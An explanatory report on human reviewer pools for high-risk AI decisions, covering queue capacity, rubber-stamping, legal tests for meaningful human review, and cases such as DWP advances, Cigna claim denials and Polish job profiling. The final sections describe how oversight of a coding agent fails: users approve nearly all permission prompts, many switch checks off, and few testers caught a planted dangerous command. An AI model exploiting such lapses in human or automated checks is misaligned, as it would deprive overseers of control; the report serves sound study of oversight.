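# Reviewer pools for high-risk AI decisions: dedicated staff, capacity limits and mixing between queues

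## What a reviewer pool is and how a case passes through it

A reviewer pool is the group of people to whom an organisation may assign cases from a given review queue. The queue holds outputs of an AI system that a person has to approve, change or reject before they take effect, such as a loan refusal or a benefit claim scored as probable fraud. Organisations set up such queues mainly for high-risk decisions, meaning those that an AI system makes or shapes and that can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights, money or livelihood. The high-risk category in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is narrower.

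The arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define that human as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They adopt the definition partly to criticize it, since it matches how most regulators think and hides the many other ways in which people affect such systems. Thousands of cases require a pool of reviewers instead of one person, and somebody then has to decide which cases go to people, how long those cases may wait, who reviews them and what the reviewer sees.

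### One request, from score to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning model on those requests before paying. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system from December 2025, describes the route a request takes.

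When someone asks for an advance, the model uses live data from their claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. A rule then routes the request based on that probability. A high-risk request goes to a DWP employee before any payment, and only a person can refuse it. DWP pays other requests automatically unless another fraud control stops them.

Other rules allow the system to refuse people without human review. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Human Review Queue Is Your P0 SLA* (2026), describes a standard policy that approves cases automatically above roughly 90% confidence, queues those between 70% and 90%, and rejects automatically below 70%. The cut-offs can be adjusted, but automatic rejection is a poor fit for high-risk decisions wherever they are set, because the people with the lowest scores never reach a reviewer.

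Her request now waits. Review time is the working time a reviewer spends on one case, not counting that wait. Capacity is the number of cases a pool can review per hour when each case gets the time a proper check needs. The definition specifies a proper check because reviewers can clear any queue by looking less carefully. Ten reviewers who each need fifteen minutes per case have a capacity of 40 cases an hour. If 50 arrive every hour, the pool is in overload, which means that proper checks of the arriving cases would take more reviewer time than the pool has. Utilisation is the reviewer time that arriving cases need divided by the reviewer time available, or 125% in this example. A capacity threshold is a level of utilisation, backlog or waiting time at which a set action must follow, such as calling in more staff.

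The wait for advances is usually short. DWP's fairness assessment of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that in the year to March 2025 the median delay was zero days for requests that no fraud control picked out, and one day for those that the model flagged and a reviewer then approved. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, though, and GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide* recommends that public bodies also track the 90th percentile and the age of the oldest unresolved case.

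The case is then assigned to a reviewer. Reviewers in a dedicated pool work on only one class of cases, at least during a shift. Those in a shared pool take several classes, so the reviewer who opens this request may have spent the morning on something different. Sharing reviewers is one way that problems in one queue spread to another. Practitioners call this spread "queue bleed" or "cross-queue contamination". Neither term has a settled definition, but the most useful sense is harm to the review of one queue caused by cases, staff, habits or labels from another.

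The reviewer sees all the available and relevant information in the file, except that DWP deliberately withholds the risk rating and the fact that a model produced the referral. DWP also mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests in with the flagged ones, so that the arrival of a case is weaker evidence of fraud. These requests resemble seeded cases, which are test cases with a known correct answer that managers place in the queue without telling the reviewer which ones they are. The difference is that nobody knows in advance whether a low-risk request is honest. The blinding may not fully work, because any reviewer can read the public record and work out where many of the cases come from.

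The reviewer then approves or declines the request. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI system's output, so approving a flagged request in effect overrides the model. At DWP the reviewer doesn't know he is doing this, and the override shows up only when somebody matches his decision to the score. If he declines, the claimant may ask again, and her underlying Universal Credit claim continues separately. Refusals of this kind are rare. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put them at around 7,000 over three years, with a direct saving of less than £5 million. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone.

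The decision then goes on record. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says it expects organisations to log what reviewers decide, including any step they take to challenge the system. Finally, the claimant can appeal through the ordinary route, as DWP has no separate process for cases that the model flagged. Appeals are a one-sided check on a pool, because an honest claimant may well contest a refusal but nobody who gets away with fraud will appeal against the payment.

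### Review, monitoring and audit

The reviewer in this example acts before the money is transferred. In monitoring, a system runs by itself while people watch its behaviour and step in when something looks wrong. Auditors examine decisions that have already taken effect.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes the first two as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" and matches them to risk, with review for medium- or high-risk systems and monitoring for low-risk ones. One of its examples of work that suits monitoring is financial fraud detection, where DWP uses review. What happens to the person if nobody checks matters more to this choice than the subject area. If someone needs the money for this week's bills, a wrong refusal harms them before any audit begins.

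Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that often went unread and, when no answer came, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. No person took part in any of these steps. Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit, done after the state had taken the money, found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong.

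### What a pool is for

Lawmakers who call for a human in the loop seldom specify what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing the process down and preserving someone's job. For a reviewer pool, four tasks matter most: catching errors in single cases, revealing faults in the AI system, supplying labels (recorded correct answers) for retraining the model, and making someone responsible for the result. Doing one of these well is poor evidence that a pool does another well.

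In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that involved a human reviewer still turned out to be wrong. This can't be compared directly with the 93% for findings made without one, since the cases that reached people may have differed from the rest. Still, the agency had people who could answer for the findings, and they let many false ones through. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. That again makes someone responsible for each finding, but it may not stop the errors.

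The advances model shows a different split, in which reviewers caught individual errors and statisticians outside the pool found the fault in the model. In DWP's figures, claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request flagged, but their flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused. Reviewers may have handled each of those files well and paid the claimant a day late, but none could have seen from a single file that the model was flagging too many older people. The statisticians found this by adding up the decisions, and DWP undertook to retrain the model.

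The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but reviewers refused the flagged requests of both groups at about the same rate. DWP treats this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model, although one could argue that a fair model should produce it, since flags are then equally well founded in both groups. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, examined the model, partly using classified information, and concluded in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not among its risk factors. If so, the disparity comes from other features of the claims, and reviewers would not find it by looking for nationality in the inputs.

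All these figures depend on the third job, the supply of labels, which makes them circular. DWP counts a flagged request as a correct referral if the reviewer refused it, so a pool that refused everything would give the model a perfect score. The department also builds the model's training target from the outcomes of past advances, so if reviewers habitually refuse some kind of claimant wrongly, the next version of the model can reproduce that error. The ICO warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt the AI system and introduce errors it would not otherwise have had. Blinding and the random low-risk cases protect against reviewers relying on the model, but not against mistakes that all the reviewers share.

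Who should sit in the pool also depends on the reviewers' job. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that a reviewer who is there for accuracy needs to know the subject, while one who is there to satisfy the law needs to know the rules on automated decisions. They also ask whether the reviewer has the authority to override the tool or can only report that it seems to have failed. A reviewer who can only report failures can still produce good labels but will not stop wrong decisions.

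### Why checking a machine is hard

Each of these jobs needs a person who really checks, and Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people worse at checking. The paper is about operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In its account, designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and the job of watching the machine.

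People are badly placed to do either. Bainbridge noted from earlier vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Making operators keep a log does not hold their attention well, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer is working properly, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can be good enough to pick out the bad ones.

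Not all of this applies to a reviewer with a case file. He doesn't have to watch a display or react within seconds, and he may have evidence that the model never had, which would make the task possible. The point about skill applies better. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance, so those staff met the full range of claimants. Reviewers who see mostly flagged requests have less chance to learn what an ordinary one looks like, and the random low-risk cases may also help with that.

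Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It differs from the problem Bainbridge describes, in which the operator misses the evidence. DWP's blinding addresses automation bias directly, because reviewers cannot defer to a score they cannot see. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without a check that could have led to a different result. A tired reviewer with a long queue will do it even without trusting the machine. Paying reviewers to be careful may not help much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate suggestions from AI, financial incentives had no consistent effect on performance, but who reviewed the outputs and how the review was organised did matter.

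### Why volume matters now

An AI system, including an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own), can make ten times as many decisions if its owner pays for more computing. Adding reviewers is harder, because the organisation has to find, hire and train each one. If we assume, for illustration, that reviewing each of the 1.4 million advances takes fifteen minutes, the work comes to 350,000 hours a year, or about 220 full-time staff. A large government department could probably find that many. Ten times as many decisions would require 2,200.

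Demand for review can also jump suddenly rather than grow steadily. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system that becomes less reliable over time, as systems do when conditions move away from those in their training data. The cautious response is to send more cases to people, which can overwhelm a fixed pool just when the organisation most needs its reviewers to be thorough. This is a mathematical model, not a record of a real pool, but the mechanism requires little more than a rule that refers doubtful cases and a staff that cannot grow quickly.

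IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that in 2026 DWP was testing another model, which would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff still making every decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the plan, says 21% of reviews find a payment error, which would mean that about four in five take up a reviewer's and a claimant's time without finding one.

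## What the law and regulators ask of a human reviewer

A human reviewer can have two different functions in law. Under EU and UK data protection law, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person really decides each case, and California will follow a similar pattern from January 2027. Under the EU AI Act, human oversight is one of many duties, and an organisation that provides it must still meet the others. An exemption for human decisions gives organisations a reason to claim that their reviewers decide even when the machine does, so regulators have had to specify what a reviewer must do for the review to count.

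### When a decision counts as automated

With limited exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, organisations that rely on an exception must offer safeguards, including meaningful human intervention, and routinely approving the system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

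The simplest cases have no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the way it deactivated drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Because the authority found no human intervention, its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

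In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because lenders make the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection, since the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would owe no explanation if it had made no decision.

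After SCHUFA, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how closely the outcome follows the score, even if a person signs it at the end. The court set no percentage threshold, however. Its ruling also concerned a score that one company supplies to another, so it is less clear how far the reasoning applies when one organisation both runs the model and employs the reviewers.

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from March of that year, explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence the result and the authority to change it. The reviewer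 should also consider the data and factors behind the decision, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, before it takes effect. Under the draft, spot checks are not a substitute because they leave some decisions unchecked. This follows from the statute, which concerns the taking of "the decision", not the average quality of a process. Spot checks may still be a good way to find faults in a model, but an unchecked refusal is not a human decision, even if people designed the system or entered the data.

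In the ICO's example of sufficient human review, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning. Nothing in the example suggests that the manager must investigate the matter from scratch.

A British organisation can also choose not to review every case. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) notes that, since the 2026 reform, an organisation can justify automated decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. But it must explain each decision, let the person comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review on request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from "human involvement" in the original decision.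 The organisation normally has a month to act on a request.

Involvement requires enough reviewers for every decision, while intervention requires only enough for the people who object. The intervention pool can be much smaller, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the refusal or gives up. One process can also include both. The ICO counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with legal effects. On that reading, DWP's automatic payments of advances may well be solely automated decisions, while its refusals are not. People who receive these payments have little reason to complain.

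The March text still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

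The final version is unlikely to change direction, because the central idea is old. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes an earlier warning from the regulator that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. In effect, the organisation has to prove that this assessment took place.

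### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO has applied this test to recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many used tools that score each applicant's suitability. Most thought the tools supported a human decision, since hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. The ICO disagreed, and says in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on the exercise, that it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

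In a case study in the report, a tool marks every candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open each one's answers. Her training taught her to review all the scores, but in practice she starts with the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions even though she clicked the button. She may still have properly reviewed a green candidate in the same round.

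In the ICO's contrasting example, the process passes because the recruiter goes through every score and profile, reads the responses, and has other material such as CVs available before deciding whom to reject. The manager who fails has the same access to candidates' answers and the same power to depart from the score, so the difference is that the recruiter reads the low scorers' files.

The manager's behaviour is reasonable from her employer's point of view, because she wants one good recruit and is most likely to find one among the green applicants. Suppose 250 applicants are red and a fair reading of each application takes four minutes. Reading them all would take nearly 17 hours, while glancing at each for five seconds would take about 20 minutes. Employers buy the tool to save that time, and the ICO acknowledges that such tools exist to reduce human labour. But it still tells employers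 either to give every candidate meaningful review or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

These findings describe how managers work but don't establish how many red candidates deserved an interview. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

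### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, generally the organisation that develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers have most of the duties in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text on human oversight as amended in July 2026. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it in a way that lets those people understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

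Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This requirement is weak because a provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, and people who know about a bias can still have it. DWP withholds the score from its reviewers, but Article 14 does not require this.

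The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one technology, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who simply endorses the first adds little. Two proper checks also take about twice the reviewer time. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there, even though a false match in these areas can be especially harmful.

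The deployer's main duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define support. It would naturally include enough time per case, but Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The Act therefore leaves the size of the pool, the length of a shift and the mix of cases to the deployer.

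Deployers don't yet have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which EU lawmakers postponed in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, essential services and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) had given these as the expected dates. The GDPR applies throughout, so companies still can't automate decisions that its Article 22 forbids them to automate.

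In May 2026 the Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk under the Act. Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the draft as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Providers can claim an exemption for some systems, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. The way people use the output may help to show that a system qualifies, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people.

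If a recruiter carefully reads every application to a job where a tool ranks the applicants, her rejections fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the tool is still high-risk under the AI Act. The two laws are consistent because Article 22 applies to how a decision was reached, while the AI Act classifies a product by its purpose. A company that uses a reviewer pool to keep its decisions outside Article 22 may still have most of its AI Act work to do.

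### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The most detailed state rules, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

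A business that fails this test must notify people, explain how the technology works and, in general, let them opt out. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, it can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. This resembles the British choice between reviewing everybody and reviewing only those who object.

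Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on the same day. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes it as narrower than the Colorado AI Act, which it replaced before that act took effect.

A second Californian law, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on one, a term the law does not define, must have a person corroborate the output using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A reviewer's inaction therefore does not count as approval, as it does in most review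 queues, where the output stands unless somebody objects.

American rules of this kind already apply mainly in health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on somebody else's recommendation.

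The insurance laws require human review only for denials. An insurer can approve claims automatically and have its doctors review only the denials, which sends far fewer cases to the pool than a rule that covers every decision. The laws also specify the reviewer's profession and the evidence required, but they don't set how long the doctor must spend on each case.

### Caseloads without a number

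Two regulators have come closer to addressing workload. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, issued them a self-assessment list, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. In the part on time for review, the EDPS asks whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, whether they are free of other tasks during oversight, and whether there are mandatory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, and that managers plant anomalies (a form of seeded case) to keep operators attentive.

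In its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. If an outside company does the reviewing, the organisation should check that the reviews take place at the right stages and as directed.

Neither the checklist nor the toolkit gives a figure for the maximum workload, which is reasonable because a lateness warning and a cancer referral need different amounts of time. But they also give no method for working one out, so the items are easy to satisfy on paper. For example, a quota of 1,400 cases per eight-hour shift counts as a maximum workload, though it allows only about twenty seconds per case. The EDPS also says that its checklist is not a formal test of compliance, so completing it does not show that an institution obeys the law.

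Of these texts, the checklist item on other tasks comes closest to recommending dedicated staff. An institution that followed it could not have people review cases between phone calls. The item doesn't specify whether reviewing loan refusals and fraud flags in the same shift counts as one task or two. The checklist also recommends rotating operators across tasks so that their performance doesn't decline from repetition. This is consistent with the first item only if operators rotate between periods of oversight, not during them.

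In the checklist, the EDPS regards a system as deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and says the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. Hiring more reviewers would therefore be the wrong response to a long queue of errors from such a system.

### The definitions on hard cases

Suppose a reviewer has an hour for each case and full power to overturn the result, but sees only the score and the applicant's name. She fails the ICO's test because she can't take into account data she hasn't seen. For reviews on request, the ICO says organisations should give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. She fails California's test for the same reason. Under the No Robo Bosses Act, the employer could not use the output because she could not corroborate it. A bank clerk who refuses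 loans based only on a SCHUFA score is in much the same position.

The AI Act is less clear about whether the reviewer is entitled to the applicant's file. The list in Article 14 covers the system's limits, its output and the means of stopping it, but no item expressly gives the overseer access to the file. One can argue that overseeing a system "effectively" requires evidence to compare with its output, or that a file is part of the "necessary support" in Article 26. Both readings seem right, but a deployer would have to infer the requirement from general wording.

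DWP's reviewers have the opposite problem, since they see the claim file but not the model's score. Several of the definitions, read literally, count against them. The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's outputs, and California wants them to analyse the output, which they can't do without seeing it. Yet they have to reach their own view of each claim, which is what the definitions are meant to ensure. The better reading is that a person decides these cases and the model only selects them for review. Regulators could say so, because an anxious compliance department might otherwise restore the score to reviewers' screens.

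A reviewer with full authority but only twenty seconds per case is the hardest to classify. He may have excellent training and every document one click away, but whether he takes the relevant data into account depends on what the documents are. A manager could compare a few clocking-in times with a rota in twenty seconds, but nobody can weigh three months of bank statements that quickly. The same pace could therefore allow genuine review in one queue and lead to rubber-stamping in another. None of the European, British or Californian texts sets a minimum time, so a regulator would have to show what the file contains, how long a competent person needs to read it, and how long this reviewer took.

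An organisation has a financial incentive to skip that calculation. At twenty seconds a case, the ten reviewers from the earlier example would clear 1,800 cases an hour instead of 40, and each decision would still carry a reviewer's name. The difference would not show in a log of approvals and overrides alone, but it would in one that also recorded when each case was opened and closed. The pace can also keep reviewers from using their formal authority to override the system. If they have to give written reasons only for overrides, they have time to approve a case but hardly enough to reject one.

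## How often reviewers approve without checking

Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

Records like this, which include review time, are rare. Most field evidence on rubber-stamping consists of override rates, which don't show whether a reviewer who agreed with the system had read the file. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving people outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they approve. The results vary too much to give a general rate of rubber-stamping. They depend heavily on what the employer asks of reviewers, and even the same people can check one kind of request carefully but not another.

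### Claims refused in batches

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system handles bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. Software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes, and if Cigna's list pairs the two, the company pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace of about 1.2 seconds per claim.

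In its published reply, Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that involves no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the tool, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims with mismatched codes. The doctor is in the same position whether or not the software counts as AI, because a computer has picked out the claim for refusal and the insurer needs a doctor's name on the letter.

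The documents don't show how many refusals were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, contested the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the company paid only after an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so the number of successful appeals is weak evidence of how many unappealed refusals were wrong.

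Cost explains why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. On those figures, a proper review would have cost more than each refusal saved.

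No court has yet decided whether this was lawful. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of a proposed class action go ahead because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate whether care is needed. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

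### Polish job counsellors and their computer

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and about a third of the unemployed were placed in the lowest one, which gave access to almost no help. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the answers, the program calculated a profile, and the counsellor could then change it. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

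Neither trust in the program nor ignorance of the option to override it explains the counsellors' approvals. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. 49.3% of counsellors had used the override option at least once.

Workload is part of the explanation. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. The program filled in eight of its 24 questions from existing records, which left the counsellor about 20 seconds for each of the other 16. Counsellors could accept the result with no further effort, but to change it they had to type a justification, and an on-screen notice warned them that the system registered every change.

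Management made this worse. The EDPS's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes insufficient training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors therefore risked trouble if they disagreed with the computer and had little to fear from accepting a bad profile, since the unemployed person couldn't appeal.

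The 0.58% figure, however, understates how much the counsellors decided. In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff also worked around the program without openly correcting it. Their earlier article shows how this could happen. The program offered 22 possible reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors picked whichever answer seemed closest, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. These counsellors were using their own judgement, though not in a way that a safeguard is meant to encourage, and the statistics recorded their decisions as agreement with the program.

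The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have defined the data that the system used. Because of that ruling, rather than the failed oversight, the government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

Two other public systems from before 2025 show similar pressures. TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The report acknowledges that this could reflect well-founded trust. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, is harder to excuse because internal targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the targets led many to process them without a proper review.

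### Permission prompts and AI-written code

The largest recent figures come from software development. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so each user acts as a reviewer pool of one. Few of these requests are high-risk decisions in the sense used here, but the task is similar because a person must decide many times a day whether to approve what the system proposes.

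Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not be a real increase. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

A comparison within the same product is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language while the user is still deciding how to do it, whereas permission requests interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well they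 detect danger.

Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. By Anthropic's count, 62% have either switched off the permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Approval rates don't include the requests that nobody saw. Reviewers of loan refusals usually can't opt out of checking cases this way, though the hiring managers in the ICO's recruitment exercise came close when they only glanced at the red candidates.

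Something similar is happening in code review, where a programmer reads a proposed change (a "pull request") before it becomes part of the product. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes a July 2026 study by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers of one mid-size company where AI-written changes were becoming more common. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from around 19% to around 84%. The figures come from a single company and don't show how carefully the remaining human reviewers read.

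Human review is even rarer in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular software repositories. About 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of these, people and agents together reviewed 4,034, and people alone reviewed 1,316. About 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review. People probably looked at more than that, because maintainers can read a change without commenting on it. However, 28% of the human comments were instructions to steer an agent, not evaluations of its code.

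Among changes that people do discuss, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that programmers approve AI code without checking it, although the extra rounds might also mean that the code needed more fixing. Both findings could be true if people review a smaller share of AI-written changes but spend longer on the ones they review.

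### Experiments with outputs known to be wrong

Anthropic has also tested reviewers with what was in effect a seeded case. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

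An automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both the software and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands in this experiment instead of 937.

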